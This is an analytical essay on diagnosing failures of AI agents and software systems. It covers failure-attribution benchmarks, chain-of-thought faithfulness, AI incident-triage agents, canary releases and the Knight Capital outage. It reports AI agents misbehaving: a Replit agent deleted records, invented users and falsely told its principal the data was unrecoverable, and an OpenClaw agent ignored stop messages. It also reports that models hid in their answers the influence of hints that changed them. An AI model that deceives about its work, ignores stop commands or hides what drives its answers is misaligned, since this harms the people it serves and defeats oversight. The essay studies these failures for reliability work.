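A diagnosis that narrowly misses the faulty step can still save a developer time. According to *DeFA* (2026), models that read Who&When traces one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of failures and came within three steps in about 60%. Coming within three steps is easy in a short trace, however. In a trace of eight steps, the average for the algorithm-assembled teams that In and colleagues studied, always naming the fourth step would be close enough unless the fault was in the eighth.

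They also object that low scores on Who&When say more about the benchmark than about the models, because it accepts only one answer per failure. Their own test ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and compares this with a ranking built from several runs of a model. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives extra weight to steps that more experts marked:

| | Teams assembled by algorithm | Teams designed by hand |
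|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Best combination of three models | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The objection is partly right, because a model that names a step one expert also marked deserves some credit, and Who&When gives it none. But a score of 0.44 suggests that models often ranked even the most widely marked steps too low in the longer traces of hand-designed teams. A more direct test would use only the steps that all three experts marked, since disagreement among the experts could not then explain a wrong answer.

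### Planted errors and the clues they leave

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves. To build the benchmark in *Who&When Pro*, researchers took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. The benchmark contains 12,326 failures covering 18 kinds of error, and the researchers knew which step they had changed in each.

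Models now diagnose some of these failures very well. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". In *VERSE* (2026), the model found the exact step in 95.6% of cases where the planted fault was a corrupted input to a tool. Across all kinds of fault, however, when reading a trace, the model identified what had gone wrong far more reliably than where. Human annotators show the same pattern.

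A planted error may be easy to find because planting it left other traces in the record. In one subset of Who&When Pro, built from an agent that plays text games, no step after the inserted error contained written reasoning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step with written reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. This method detects the researchers' edit, so it would be useless on a failure that nobody had planted.

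The same audit examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. A simple classifier that read one message at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall because it did better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. GPT-4.1 would have scored higher overall if the benchmark had contained a smaller share of planted errors. Developers need to diagnose natural failures, so they should give more weight to scores on those, even when the labels are less certain.

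The collection is also unusual because it excludes planted errors that did no harm. Every failure in it therefore has a step that changed the outcome, while many of the natural failures that Naagarajan and Streif replayed had no step that made success impossible.

In the VERSE experiments, the model's attributions were right 95% of the time when its stated confidence was above 85%, and these cases made up 45% of the total. The model was overconfident in the middle of the range. If the same pattern held for natural failures, developers could accept the most confident attributions and spend their time on the rest.

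### Does written reasoning report what drove the answer?

Someone who wants to know why a single model gave a wrong answer can read its chain of thought. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, this text is an indirect signal. It helps only if its contents depend on what produced the answer.

In hint experiments, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a misleading one, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning or in the answer it showed the user.

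*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this design to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are models that write out their reasoning before answering and that anyone can download. In 10,506 cases a hint influenced the answer:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.3% |
| In its answer only | 0.5% |
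| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A person who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases, and one who also read the reasoning would have learned of it in 88%. The lack of any mention is therefore much stronger evidence that a hint had no effect when the person has read the reasoning too. Suppose that hints determine half of a model's answers, and that the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If the answer does not mention a hint, the chance that one determined it is still 40%. If the reasoning does not mention one either, the chance falls to about 11%.

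The rates behind these averages vary widely between models and between kinds of hint. For some models, when a hint appealed to consistency or involved something unethical, more than 90% of the acknowledgements appeared only in the reasoning, not in the answer. An operator would need to know the rate for the particular model and kind of influence, and nobody has measured it for new kinds of influence.

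A model's explanation can also mention a hint without reporting its effect on the answer. For example, the model can write that the professor favours C and that it is setting this aside, then give an argument for C. A reader who did not know that the model had chosen B without the hint might well believe that the hint had no effect. The experimenters could also search for a hint they had written themselves, whereas an engineer investigating a real failure has to notice the relevant sentence among many others without knowing what to look for.

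Written reasoning can mislead without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes cases in which a model reached its answer through a plainly illogical step and presented that step as sound. To test whether the models had failed to recognise the bad logic, the researchers showed each model its own work in a separate session and asked it to point out illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases, but the weaker Qwen 72B did so in only 3 of 10.

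Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions (71%). If it had flagged bad reasoning at the same rate, it would have had only about a 1% chance of catching all 13 bad cases, so it probably did recognise them. But a developer using the same check would get about three false alarms for every real case.

The hint experiments arguably test written reasoning where it matters least, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without working anything out in text. On a task with more steps than a model can manage internally, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the text must contain at least part of what produced the answer. Researchers can check this by altering an intermediate result, such as one line of a long multiplication, and seeing whether the final answer changes.

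This argument is most convincing for long tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, discussed their message board in their reasoning while planning how to use it. But a task can require a model to write down its method without requiring it to explain why it chose it. The calculator in the laptop trace may need to write 40 × 600 × 1.2, but it can do so without considering whether the price already included tax.

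The 2026 hint results cannot show how far the reply is right, because following a hint takes little reasoning. They do support the narrower conclusion that investigators should read the reasoning as well as the answer, and should not treat a cause's absence from either as proof that it had no effect. Researchers could test the reply by planting the same kind of cause in tasks of varying difficulty and checking whether models mention it more often in the harder ones.

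### Time pressure, missing records and simultaneous faults

The people in these experiments could take their time, because nothing got worse while they read. The experts who worked for In and colleagues spent about 31 minutes on each trace from a hand-designed team and 14 on each of the shorter ones, for a total of roughly 346 hours. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 lasted 25 minutes, less time than these experts spent on one trace from a hand-designed team.

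Models read faster than people, but the experiments do not measure whether they would give a good answer before a fault spread. The most accurate method that Chen and colleagues tested also reran the system from the suspected step to see what changed. Rerunning it raised accuracy in identifying the exact step from 30.3% to 33.3%. Operators of a live system may be unable to rerun it, or may cause further damage by trying.

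Most of the experiments also begin with a run already known to have failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes, however, that failed runs by groups of agents often finish without an error message, and that models asked to judge such runs can disagree about the cause even when they see the same material. The main results of Chen and colleagues come from tests in which the model also had the correct answer to the original task, which an operator who needed the agents would seldom have. Without that answer, accuracy at identifying the exact step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

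Naagarajan and Streif tested whether a monitor could notice silent failures. A model that read the transcripts called 99% of runs failures, including nearly all the successful ones. Measuring how far a model's internal activity differed from its activity in successful runs worked better. Given one failed and one successful run, this method ranked the failed run as more suspicious about 79% of the time, while comparing the text of the runs did so about 55% of the time. But if 5% of runs fail and the monitor flags 10% of the successful ones, three out of four alarms are false.

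Missing records make attribution much harder, and here there is a direct measurement. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this alone prevents reliable attribution in at least 21% of its failures. For their own benchmark, they recorded everything that 220 failed runs produced, then hid parts of the record:

| What the model could see | Right component | Right step |
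|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs and no description of the system | 54% | 17% |

The laptop trace shows why missing information makes it harder to identify the step where an error began than the component involved. A reader who sees only "£600 each" can guess that the researcher was involved, but needs the supplier's page and the planner's exact request to tell whether the error began at step 1 or step 2.

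The researchers removed the same kind of record from every trace, so the gaps were uniform. During an incident, the fault itself may destroy or delay records. At Three Mile Island, the printed list of alarms fell hours behind, and at Cloudflare, some internal systems that staff relied on went down with the network.

Real traces often contain several faults, but the traces used in the experiments rarely do. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, a collection of 143 traces with labelled errors, 81% contain more than one error and the average is four. The CoEvo-RSI tests kept only traces with a single error, and the attribution test in *VERSE* planted one fault in each trace. A separate *VERSE* experiment planted faults in pairs, and this made 81% of previously successful runs fail, more than with either fault alone. That result does not show whether a model could have found both faults.

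*POIROT* (2026) tests conditions closer to those operators face. It simulates a medical team of seven components, including AI agents, equipment and a patient's parent, and allows any combination of them to be at fault. That gives 2⁷ = 128 possible answers, so a random guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The planted faults are deliberately plausible. In one, an agent acting as a doctor understates a patient's pain and argues coherently against the right treatment. In another, the parent cites real research to press for more sessions than the protocol allows.

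Hint experiments usually have only one planted cause per question, which makes its effect easier to detect. If a question contains two hints that both favour C, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Anthropic's engineers had a similar problem in 2025, when two faults could each make Claude lose its most probable word, and the symptom continued after they fixed one of them.

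## AI agents that diagnose incidents

In most of those experiments, the models read records of runs that had already ended. An agent that responds to an alarm on a live service has to decide which records to fetch while the fault continues. Software companies now use such agents for root-cause analysis, which means finding which part of a system failed first and why.

### From an alarm to a diagnosis in 13 minutes

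*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an incident at Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool. At 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, an alarm went off because answers from an AI model that customers were using through Kiro were stalling partway through. An agent investigated and, within 13 minutes and 35 seconds of the alarm, posted a diagnosis, its evidence and a recommended action. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and replied with one sentence. The post appeared on Kiro's own blog and the agent ran on Kiro, so the post is also an advertisement.

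A program watches the queue of alarms and starts a separate agent session for each one. The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks, each a short guide to one situation, and opens only those that match. It measures the problem, lists the causes that could produce it, and runs queries to eliminate them. Somarouthu gives four possible causes for a drop in availability. An agent might separate them like this:

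| Possible cause | What the agent could check |
|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Whether errors rise with traffic |
| Fraud or an attack | Whether a few accounts send most of the requests |
| A bad software release | Whether errors began just after it, and only on updated servers |
| A badly set alarm | Whether users' requests are in fact succeeding |

The agent uses each result to choose its next query. Because 96.9% of its tool calls only read data, it can run many at once without making the fault worse. For difficult judgements, it consults models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. The models can also agree and be wrong, because all three may rely on the same outdated playbook.

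A week earlier, another alarm had looked like a shortage of capacity across a whole model. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. That is strong evidence against a general shortage, which would have affected every group. (The post also says that the other groups had no errors, which leaves 3.5% unexplained.)

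Both cases are successes that the team chose to describe. Somarouthu gives no rate of wrong diagnoses and no comparison with how long engineers used to take. He mentions hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs, but these figures don't give an error rate, because a correction may concern a small detail and engineers can correct only the mistakes they notice. In the Sunday case, the agent could not determine whether the cause was a software bug or a change in capacity. The engineer had to settle that in one sentence, and the post does not say which cause was right.

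In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, also a company's account of its own product, an engineer describes building an agent to investigate failures in the company's automated software tests. When about 44 tests on a new service did not run, Claude found that they had disappeared after someone turned on a feature that morning. The engineer says a problem like this used to take about an hour to investigate and fix.

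### Scores on recorded outages

Scores are lower in independent tests. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market. It includes 68 gigabytes of telemetry, the data a system produces about itself: metrics such as processor load, logs of events, and records of how requests passed between services. The model must identify the failed component, the reason for the failure, the start time to within a minute, or some combination of these. It gets a point only if every part of its answer is right.

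This test is easier than a real incident in several ways. The model is given the half hour to examine, the number of failures in it, and a list of every possible component and reason. The telecom system has only five possible reasons, so a random guess is right one time in five when a question asks only for the reason. The test also leaves out some failures that engineers on call have to deal with. Three engineers checked 412 failures and removed 77 (19%) because the telemetry was missing, did not reveal a cause, or pointed to a different cause from the recorded one.

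Scores have roughly tripled since the benchmark appeared:

| System | Failures diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, given a sample of the telemetry (2025) | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.5, given metrics that engineers had picked as useful (2025) | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5, writing its own code to search the telemetry (2025) | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 34.9% |
| RCAFlow without its knowledge base (2026) | 12% |
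| RCAFlow with its knowledge base (2026) | 39% |

The Opus figure comes from LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a third-party listing. The RCAFlow figures are averages over all 335 failures, calculated from scores in Gopal and Krishnan (2026), *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* RCAFlow turns troubleshooting documents into workflows for a model to follow. Its knowledge base is a file of rules about handling faults in these systems. RCAFlow solved more than three times as many failures with the file as without it.

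Gopal and Krishnan tested the value of such knowledge directly. They gave GPT-5.2 the same list of unusual readings each time and changed only the written guidance. The online market runs on two similar installations, so they could extract rules from failures with known causes on one and try them on the other:

| Guidance | Solved, out of 78 |
|---|---|
| A five-step procedure | 11 |
| The procedure and rules based only on the names of the faults and metrics | 15 |
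| The procedure and rules compiled by hand with an AI assistant | 19 |
| The procedure and rules extracted from failures on the other installation | 28 |

Removing the procedure, with no rules supplied, raised the number of cases solved from 11 to 22, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) likewise reports that simple setups diagnosed faults better than hand-crafted agents. One step of the procedure favoured whichever anomaly began first, and deleting that instruction alone raised the number solved by eight. Causes come before effects, but the first anomaly may be unrelated to the fault. If each of OpenRCA's 1,263 kinds of metric had a 1% chance of an unrelated anomaly in any half hour, there would be about 13 such anomalies, and one could easily begin before the real fault.

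The original OpenRCA agent has a similar weakness. Gopal and Krishnan observed that it often skipped some of the files and settled on the first anomaly it found, much as the crew at Three Mile Island kept their first explanation. Yun, Lee and colleagues ran the full benchmark on five models, for a total of 1,675 runs, and sorted the failures into 12 types. According to Gopal and Krishnan, the most common types persisted in the stronger models, and better prompts alone did not remove them.

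Newer models do better on a different benchmark. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 incidents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The agent searches a saved copy of the alerts, logs and settings and lists the parts responsible. It scores zero if it misses any of them, and otherwise scores the share of its list that is correct. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at the launch in May. In a later table, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol is first with 56.2%.

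An agent that always found the cause but also always listed one part that hadn't caused the incident would score 50%, so a score of 56% doesn't mean that the agent diagnosed 56% of incidents. Long investigations often ended with the agent listing extra parts like this. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. Some of the penalised answers named the tool that the testers had used to plant the fault. That penalty seems harsh, because the tool did cause the fault.

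None of these scores apply directly to Kiro's agent. It can consult playbooks and hundreds of past investigations, and the OpenRCA results suggest that such knowledge matters a great deal. The agent may therefore be very good with alarms its engineers have seen before and much worse with new ones. It can also give answers that are useful but would score nothing on OpenRCA, such as "a bug or a change in capacity". Even a company choosing between published methods should test them on its own system. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) warns against assuming that the method with the best average across 11 systems is the best for any one of them.

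### Correct answers on incomplete evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having enough evidence for it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) checked whether agents had collected the evidence that a diagnosis required. GPT-5 named the right cause in 68% of cases on each of two test systems. In 33% of all cases on one system and 29% on the other, it was right but had not collected all the evidence. These cases make up between two-fifths and half of its correct diagnoses. The paper attributes the missing evidence mainly to agents stopping too early. Qwen3-14B, a small model, more often collected all the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

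An unsupported diagnosis is less useful to an engineer deciding whether to act than the agent's benchmark accuracy suggests. The agent may have matched the symptoms to a familiar pattern, which will fail when a new fault produces the same symptoms. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenRCA 2.0* that earlier datasets let models succeed by matching patterns, because they label only the cause and not the path from cause to symptom. The researchers planted faults so that they could reconstruct the path. According to the summary in *DataTrace* (2026), a large share of the correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence. Traversal, a company that sells diagnostic software, similarly argues in *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* that choosing a labelled answer from ambiguous evidence is not diagnosis.

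Vague answers can also earn good scores. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) had models predict causes from written incident reports. In one case, file uploads were failing because of a load balancer configuration change. The model correctly said that uploads were affected but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. It scored well on metrics based on shared wording because it repeated the symptom, although an engineer would have learned nothing from the answer.

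Evidence from agents working inside large cloud companies is scarce. The closest thing to a field study is *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), which tested an agent on past incidents from a large IT corporation. Giving the agent engineers' discussions of the incidents did not significantly improve its results, which surprised the researchers. Because the incidents were already over, the study could not measure whether the agent's advice would have shortened an outage or misled engineers. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

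### Bainbridge's ironies

Even if the agents become accurate on nearly all routine incidents, people will still have to handle the rest. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits, argues that automation makes people worse at this. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators "an arbitrary collection of tasks", including taking over when something goes wrong.

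Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without practice. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. The first people to supervise an automated plant may manage well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. An operator who takes over suddenly also has no time to get a sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do this.

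Supervising the automation is no easier. People cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so alarms have to do it, and somebody must notice when the alarms fail. A controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge also asked how operators are supposed to judge a computer's decisions if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

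Her argument applies to Kiro even though its agent mostly reads data. Engineers who approve the agent's diagnoses get little practice in making their own, but will have to make one when the agent can't. The agents may eventually get worse too. The rules that helped most in Gopal and Krishnan's experiment came from failures whose causes were already known, and Kiro's engineers correct the agent and review its playbooks. If those engineers can no longer tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, mistakes will enter the playbooks and the agent will repeat them.

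However, many alarms are false or trivial, and an engineer woken at 3 a.m. to dismiss one learns very little. Without the agent, a tired person would often handle the incident, or nobody would until morning. Bainbridge also wanted computers to decide by methods that the operator could follow, and an agent that links each claim to the query behind it comes closer to this than the controllers of 1983 did. *JustDiag!* (2026) proposes that the agent should also record which alternatives it considered, what evidence contradicted its answer, and whether it stopped because it had resolved the case or because it had no further hypotheses to test.

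An engineer who starts by reading the agent's diagnosis loses some of the advantage of an independent view, even if the record is good. At Three Mile Island, the supervisor who reportedly suggested closing the block valve had just arrived and had not spent two hours believing the relief valve was shut.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. For engineers on call, this could mean diagnosing some alarms without the agent. She expected operators of the most reliable systems to need the most training, because they would have the least experience of failure. Her evidence came from other industries, though, and how quickly software engineers lose their diagnostic skills is an open question.

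### Tane and Hochstein on agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), Boris Tane proposes that agents do more than Kiro's does. They would respond to incidents first, fix what they can, and call a person only when stuck, with the evidence already assembled. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, argues that on-call work exists to ration human attention. Teams set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore small changes that later become outages. Agents' attention is less scarce, so they could investigate thousands of weak signals. Agents are also writing more of the software, which changes faster than people can investigate it.

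The warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack support his view. Different teams saw the agents' message board in May and June, and nobody connected the two sightings. An agent that searched earlier reports whenever a new alert arrived might well have connected them.

But checking more signals also produces more false diagnoses. If an agent investigates 1,000 weak signals a day, two of which are real faults, and wrongly finds a fault in 1% of the others, it will report about ten imaginary faults and two real ones. Tane thinks an investigation should end in a proposed code change for an engineer to accept or reject. That engineer would have to judge about a dozen proposals a day, most of them unnecessary but all with convincing explanations.

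Lorin Hochstein replied to Tane a day later with *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on Hochstein's blog, Surfing Complexity. Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will fix many incidents and that a controller must be complex to handle a system with many possible states. But he worries that an agent, itself an extremely complex system, will one day meet a fault it cannot handle, try to repair it and make it worse. People would join late and have to understand the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and the behaviour of the agent, which might still be making changes.

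The incident Hochstein describes is a prediction, and his main evidence that agents behave unexpectedly is the Hugging Face attack. Those agents were taking a hacking test with their safeguards off, which is very different from repairing a web service. But an agent with a fault it cannot repair is in much the same position as an agent with an impossible task, and OpenAI's agents did not give up. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage is a simpler precedent, since engineers caused it by using a safety feature in a situation where nobody had tried it before.

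The disagreement depends heavily on whether an agent can detect when it is unable to diagnose an incident. If it can, Tane's plan works, because a person arrives before the agent has done any harm. The evidence is mixed. The model in the *VERSE* experiments was reliable when it was most confident, but those experiments used faults planted in traces. On *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 often stopped before it had the evidence it needed, and the models in *CloudIR-Bench* invented plausible causes when they had too little information. If an agent failed on 10 incidents in 100 and recognised eight of those failures, it would act on a wrong diagnosis in the other two, which are the incidents Hochstein fears.

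### Evidence that would decide between them

Tane proposes a trial that any team can run. The team gives an agent read access and assigns it the noisiest alarm. The agent posts its diagnosis before an engineer looks, and after two weeks the team counts how often the engineers concluded anything that the agent had not.

This trial takes little effort and is worth running, but it would make the agent look better than it is. An alarm that everyone ignores is nearly always false, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would do well. If 1% of the alarms are real and 60 go off in two weeks, there is a 55% chance that all 60 are false. The engineers would also read the agent's answer first, which would partly explain why they agreed with it. A better trial would have them write down their own diagnosis of some alarms before seeing the agent's, and compare both with the cause established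 later.

Average speed would be a poor measure of success. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 95 are routine and five are hard:

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to diagnose a routine incident | 45 min | 15 min |
| Time to diagnose a hard incident | 120 min | 180 min |
| Average | 49 min | 23 min |

The hard incidents take an hour longer, as Bainbridge would expect, yet the average falls by more than half. If a minute of a hard incident does more than 9.5 times as much damage as a minute of a routine one, the company is worse off. Companies that publish results should therefore report severe incidents separately, along with the time that engineers lost to wrong diagnoses.

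Severe incidents are too rare for one company to learn much from them. By the formula used earlier for Claude, detecting a rise in misdiagnosis from 20% to 30% would take about 250 incidents with agents and 250 without. A company with five severe incidents a year would need 50 years to collect either group. Companies could pool their records or run drills. In one drill, they would plant a fault, switch the agent off, and compare engineers who have relied on agents for a year with engineers who have not. In another, they would give the agent a fault it cannot repair, on a copy of the system, and see whether it calls for help or keeps making changes.

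## Monitoring and intervening when the cause is uncertain

Engineers who misdiagnose a fault can make it worse by trying to repair it. On 1 August 2012, a 45-minute software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital cost the company more than $460 million. One attempted repair spread the fault from one server to seven others. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

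### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's order router, SMARS, ran on eight servers. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. For a New York Stock Exchange programme starting that day, engineers wrote new code and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest the rest of the function.

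From 27 July a technician installed the new code on a few servers at a time and missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept trading regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails, starting at 8:01 a.m., containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them after the market opened either, although they named a function that should not have been running. Senior staff were watching a much more ambiguous signal, a huge position building up in an account that collected trades from several sources.

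The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so these servers began running Power Peg too. If orders were spread evenly, the fault went from affecting one order in eight to all of them. Undoing the latest change is usually a good first step, but the old software had worked for years only because no orders carried the flag. A safe rollback would also have had to stop the flagged orders.

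### Acting without a diagnosis

Knight could instead have disconnected SMARS from the market. The table compares this with other actions, under the real cause and two others that the staff might reasonably have suspected:

| Action | Old code on one server (the real cause) | Bug in the new code | Bad orders from another Knight system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the router | Stops the trades | Stops the trades | Stops the trades |
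| Remove the new code | Spreads the fault | Stops the trades | No effect |
| Shut down the eighth server | Stops the trades | No effect | Stops about an eighth of them |
| Keep trading and investigate | Losses continue | Losses continue | Losses continue |

Disconnecting the router stops the losses whatever the cause, while removing the new code helps only if the diagnosis is right. But disconnecting also loses business, because SMARS handled about 1% of US share trading and Knight's customers expected it to work. Suppose that an hour's disconnection would cost $1 million, the faulty server is losing $2 million a minute, and the engineers are 80% sure that the new code is to blame. If they remove it and are wrong, all eight servers will lose money, at a total of $16 million a minute. If they take five minutes to notice, they will lose $80 million, so a 20% chance of being wrong carries an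 expected loss of $16 million. On these figures, they should disconnect the router unless they are almost 99% sure of the diagnosis.

Closing the block valve at Three Mile Island and stopping OpenAI's hacking evaluation on 27 June were similarly safe actions. Some systems have no such action. A pilot cannot switch off an aircraft in flight, and a hospital may depend on a faulty program to schedule surgery. Designers can sometimes create a safe action by building a reduced mode that the system can safely fall back on, as Cloudflare has since done for its bot detector.

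Reliability engineers at large software companies already try to separate stopping the damage from explaining it. According to Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, engineers usually act quickly to limit an outage and fix its cause later. But the first response can be dangerous too. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when Google's engineers tried to relieve overloaded servers by dropping some of the load and caused further failures. They conclude that engineers should accept risky responses only in severe outages and should test them beforehand. Acting first can also destroy evidence. Restarting a server clears its memory, so it is worth saving a copy first if that takes only seconds.

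### Measuring the outcome

Knight's staff would have found the fault sooner if they had compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If customers have asked for 1,000 shares and the router has bought 50,000, something is wrong whatever the cause. Knight had no such check. Another part of its software detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send that information to SMARS. The tool staff used to monitor the firm's positions fell behind when trading was heavy. It also sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them.

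A 2021 outage at Google shows how a bad measurement can make an otherwise working program fail. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that reduced the computing quota of services that consistently used less than their share. The program received a usage figure for a critical service that was much too low, and correctly calculated a much smaller quota from it. It held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but no one was notified that the reduction was pending. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. Engineers had studied the quota calculation closely but the usage figure much less. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this imbalance is common in the systems they have analysed since.

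An AI agent's account of what it did can differ greatly from the outcome. The student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Replit coding agent that deleted 1,206 records of executives and invented about 4,000 users. The agent then falsely told the investor it was working for that the lost data could not be recovered. If all these records were in one table, a monitor that counted rows would have shown an increase of about 2,800. Comparing the table with a backup would have revealed the damage, but such a comparison takes more work to build than a row count. For many tasks, such as giving advice, there is nothing to compare the result with.

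### Testing the service that users receive

An evaluation can also miss a fault because it uses different servers or settings from those customers use. Google had this problem in a Calendar outage, where many tests ran but none followed the same path through the software as real use. Anthropic's published accounts do not include the number of faults caught by the continuous evaluations it promised in 2025.

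The main cost is the number of answers needed. Engineers can reduce it by sending the same questions to two groups of servers and looking only at questions that one group gets right and the other gets wrong. If w is the share of such questions and d is the drop in accuracy they want to detect, the number of questions is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,w}{d^2}.$$

This is the formula used earlier for Claude, with w replacing 2p(1 − p), the share of disagreements expected when the two sets of answers are unrelated. At 80% accuracy that share is 0.32, which gave the earlier figure of about 2,800 answers per group for a three-point drop. If using the same questions reduces the disagreements to 10%, about 870 answers per group are enough. A company with 20 groups of servers would still need more than 17,000 answers for each round of tests.

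Testing an agent this way is riskier than testing a chatbot, because an agent on a live system can send real emails and delete real files. Engineers can give it dummy accounts, but then the test no longer matches what customers use.

### One change at a time

When engineers release one change and watch the result before releasing the next, they know what to suspect if something breaks. Companies that release many changes cannot always do this. Watching 100 changes a week for two hours each, one after another, would take 200 hours, but a week has only 168.

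Engineers can release several changes at once, each to its own random half of the servers, and compare the two halves for each change. About a quarter of the servers will have any given pair of changes, so a fault that two changes cause only in combination will appear there. This method requires plenty of traffic and an accurate record of what each server was running.

Delaying changes can also cause faults. In March 2022, Google removed a database field from its payments system after engineers had deleted every use of it from the code. But one part of the system released new versions slowly, and its live version still used the field. The removal caused an outage that stopped customers from paying and postponed a Pokémon GO event. Walcer and colleagues conclude that frequent, well-tested releases cause fewer such surprises.

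Engineers also need to connect complaints with changes. A training exercise at SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, lists errors, the release timeline and customer complaints as the three kinds of information an engineer needs to decide whether to roll back a release. For an AI product, each complaint would ideally include the model, software version, settings and server group. Engineers could then group complaints by what the users had in common, which would have helped with the Claude Code bug of March 2026.

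### Canary releases

Knight installed its new code in stages, but engineers could not learn from this how the code handled the new programme's orders, because there were none until 1 August. A canary release is useful only if people use the new version and someone has decided what would count as failure. Each team at Cloudflare now has to specify in advance how it will measure whether a release has worked, and what to do if it has not.

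A small canary release can miss a rare fault. If a change breaks one request in 10,000, there is only a 63% chance that the fault will occur at least once in a canary that handles 10,000 requests. Raising this to 95% takes about 30,000 requests, and a single failure may look like an ordinary error. Running the canary longer helps, but it also delays good changes. Some faults appear only under particular patterns of use, such as the hour-long break that triggered the bug in Claude Code.

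The evidence for canary releases is mostly retrospective. Walcer and colleagues say a canary release would have limited a 13-minute YouTube outage caused by a change to its cache settings, and Cloudflare thinks the same of its two large outages in 2025. Both judgements are convincing because those faults were obvious within minutes, but neither company has published how many faults its canaries catch and miss.

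### Stopping an agent in time

Google's engineers recommend choosing a "Big Red Button", a simple action that undoes a risky change, before making the change. One of them narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a change could spread from it. But in Cloudflare's outage of December 2025, the emergency switch itself caused the failure, so teams have to test the switch on each kind of thing they might need to turn off.

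A stop command should work regardless of how the system it is meant to stop responds. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent, OpenClaw, began deleting her emails in bulk. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ended the program by hand. Her messages were more text for the model to interpret, but ending the program didn't depend on the model's response.

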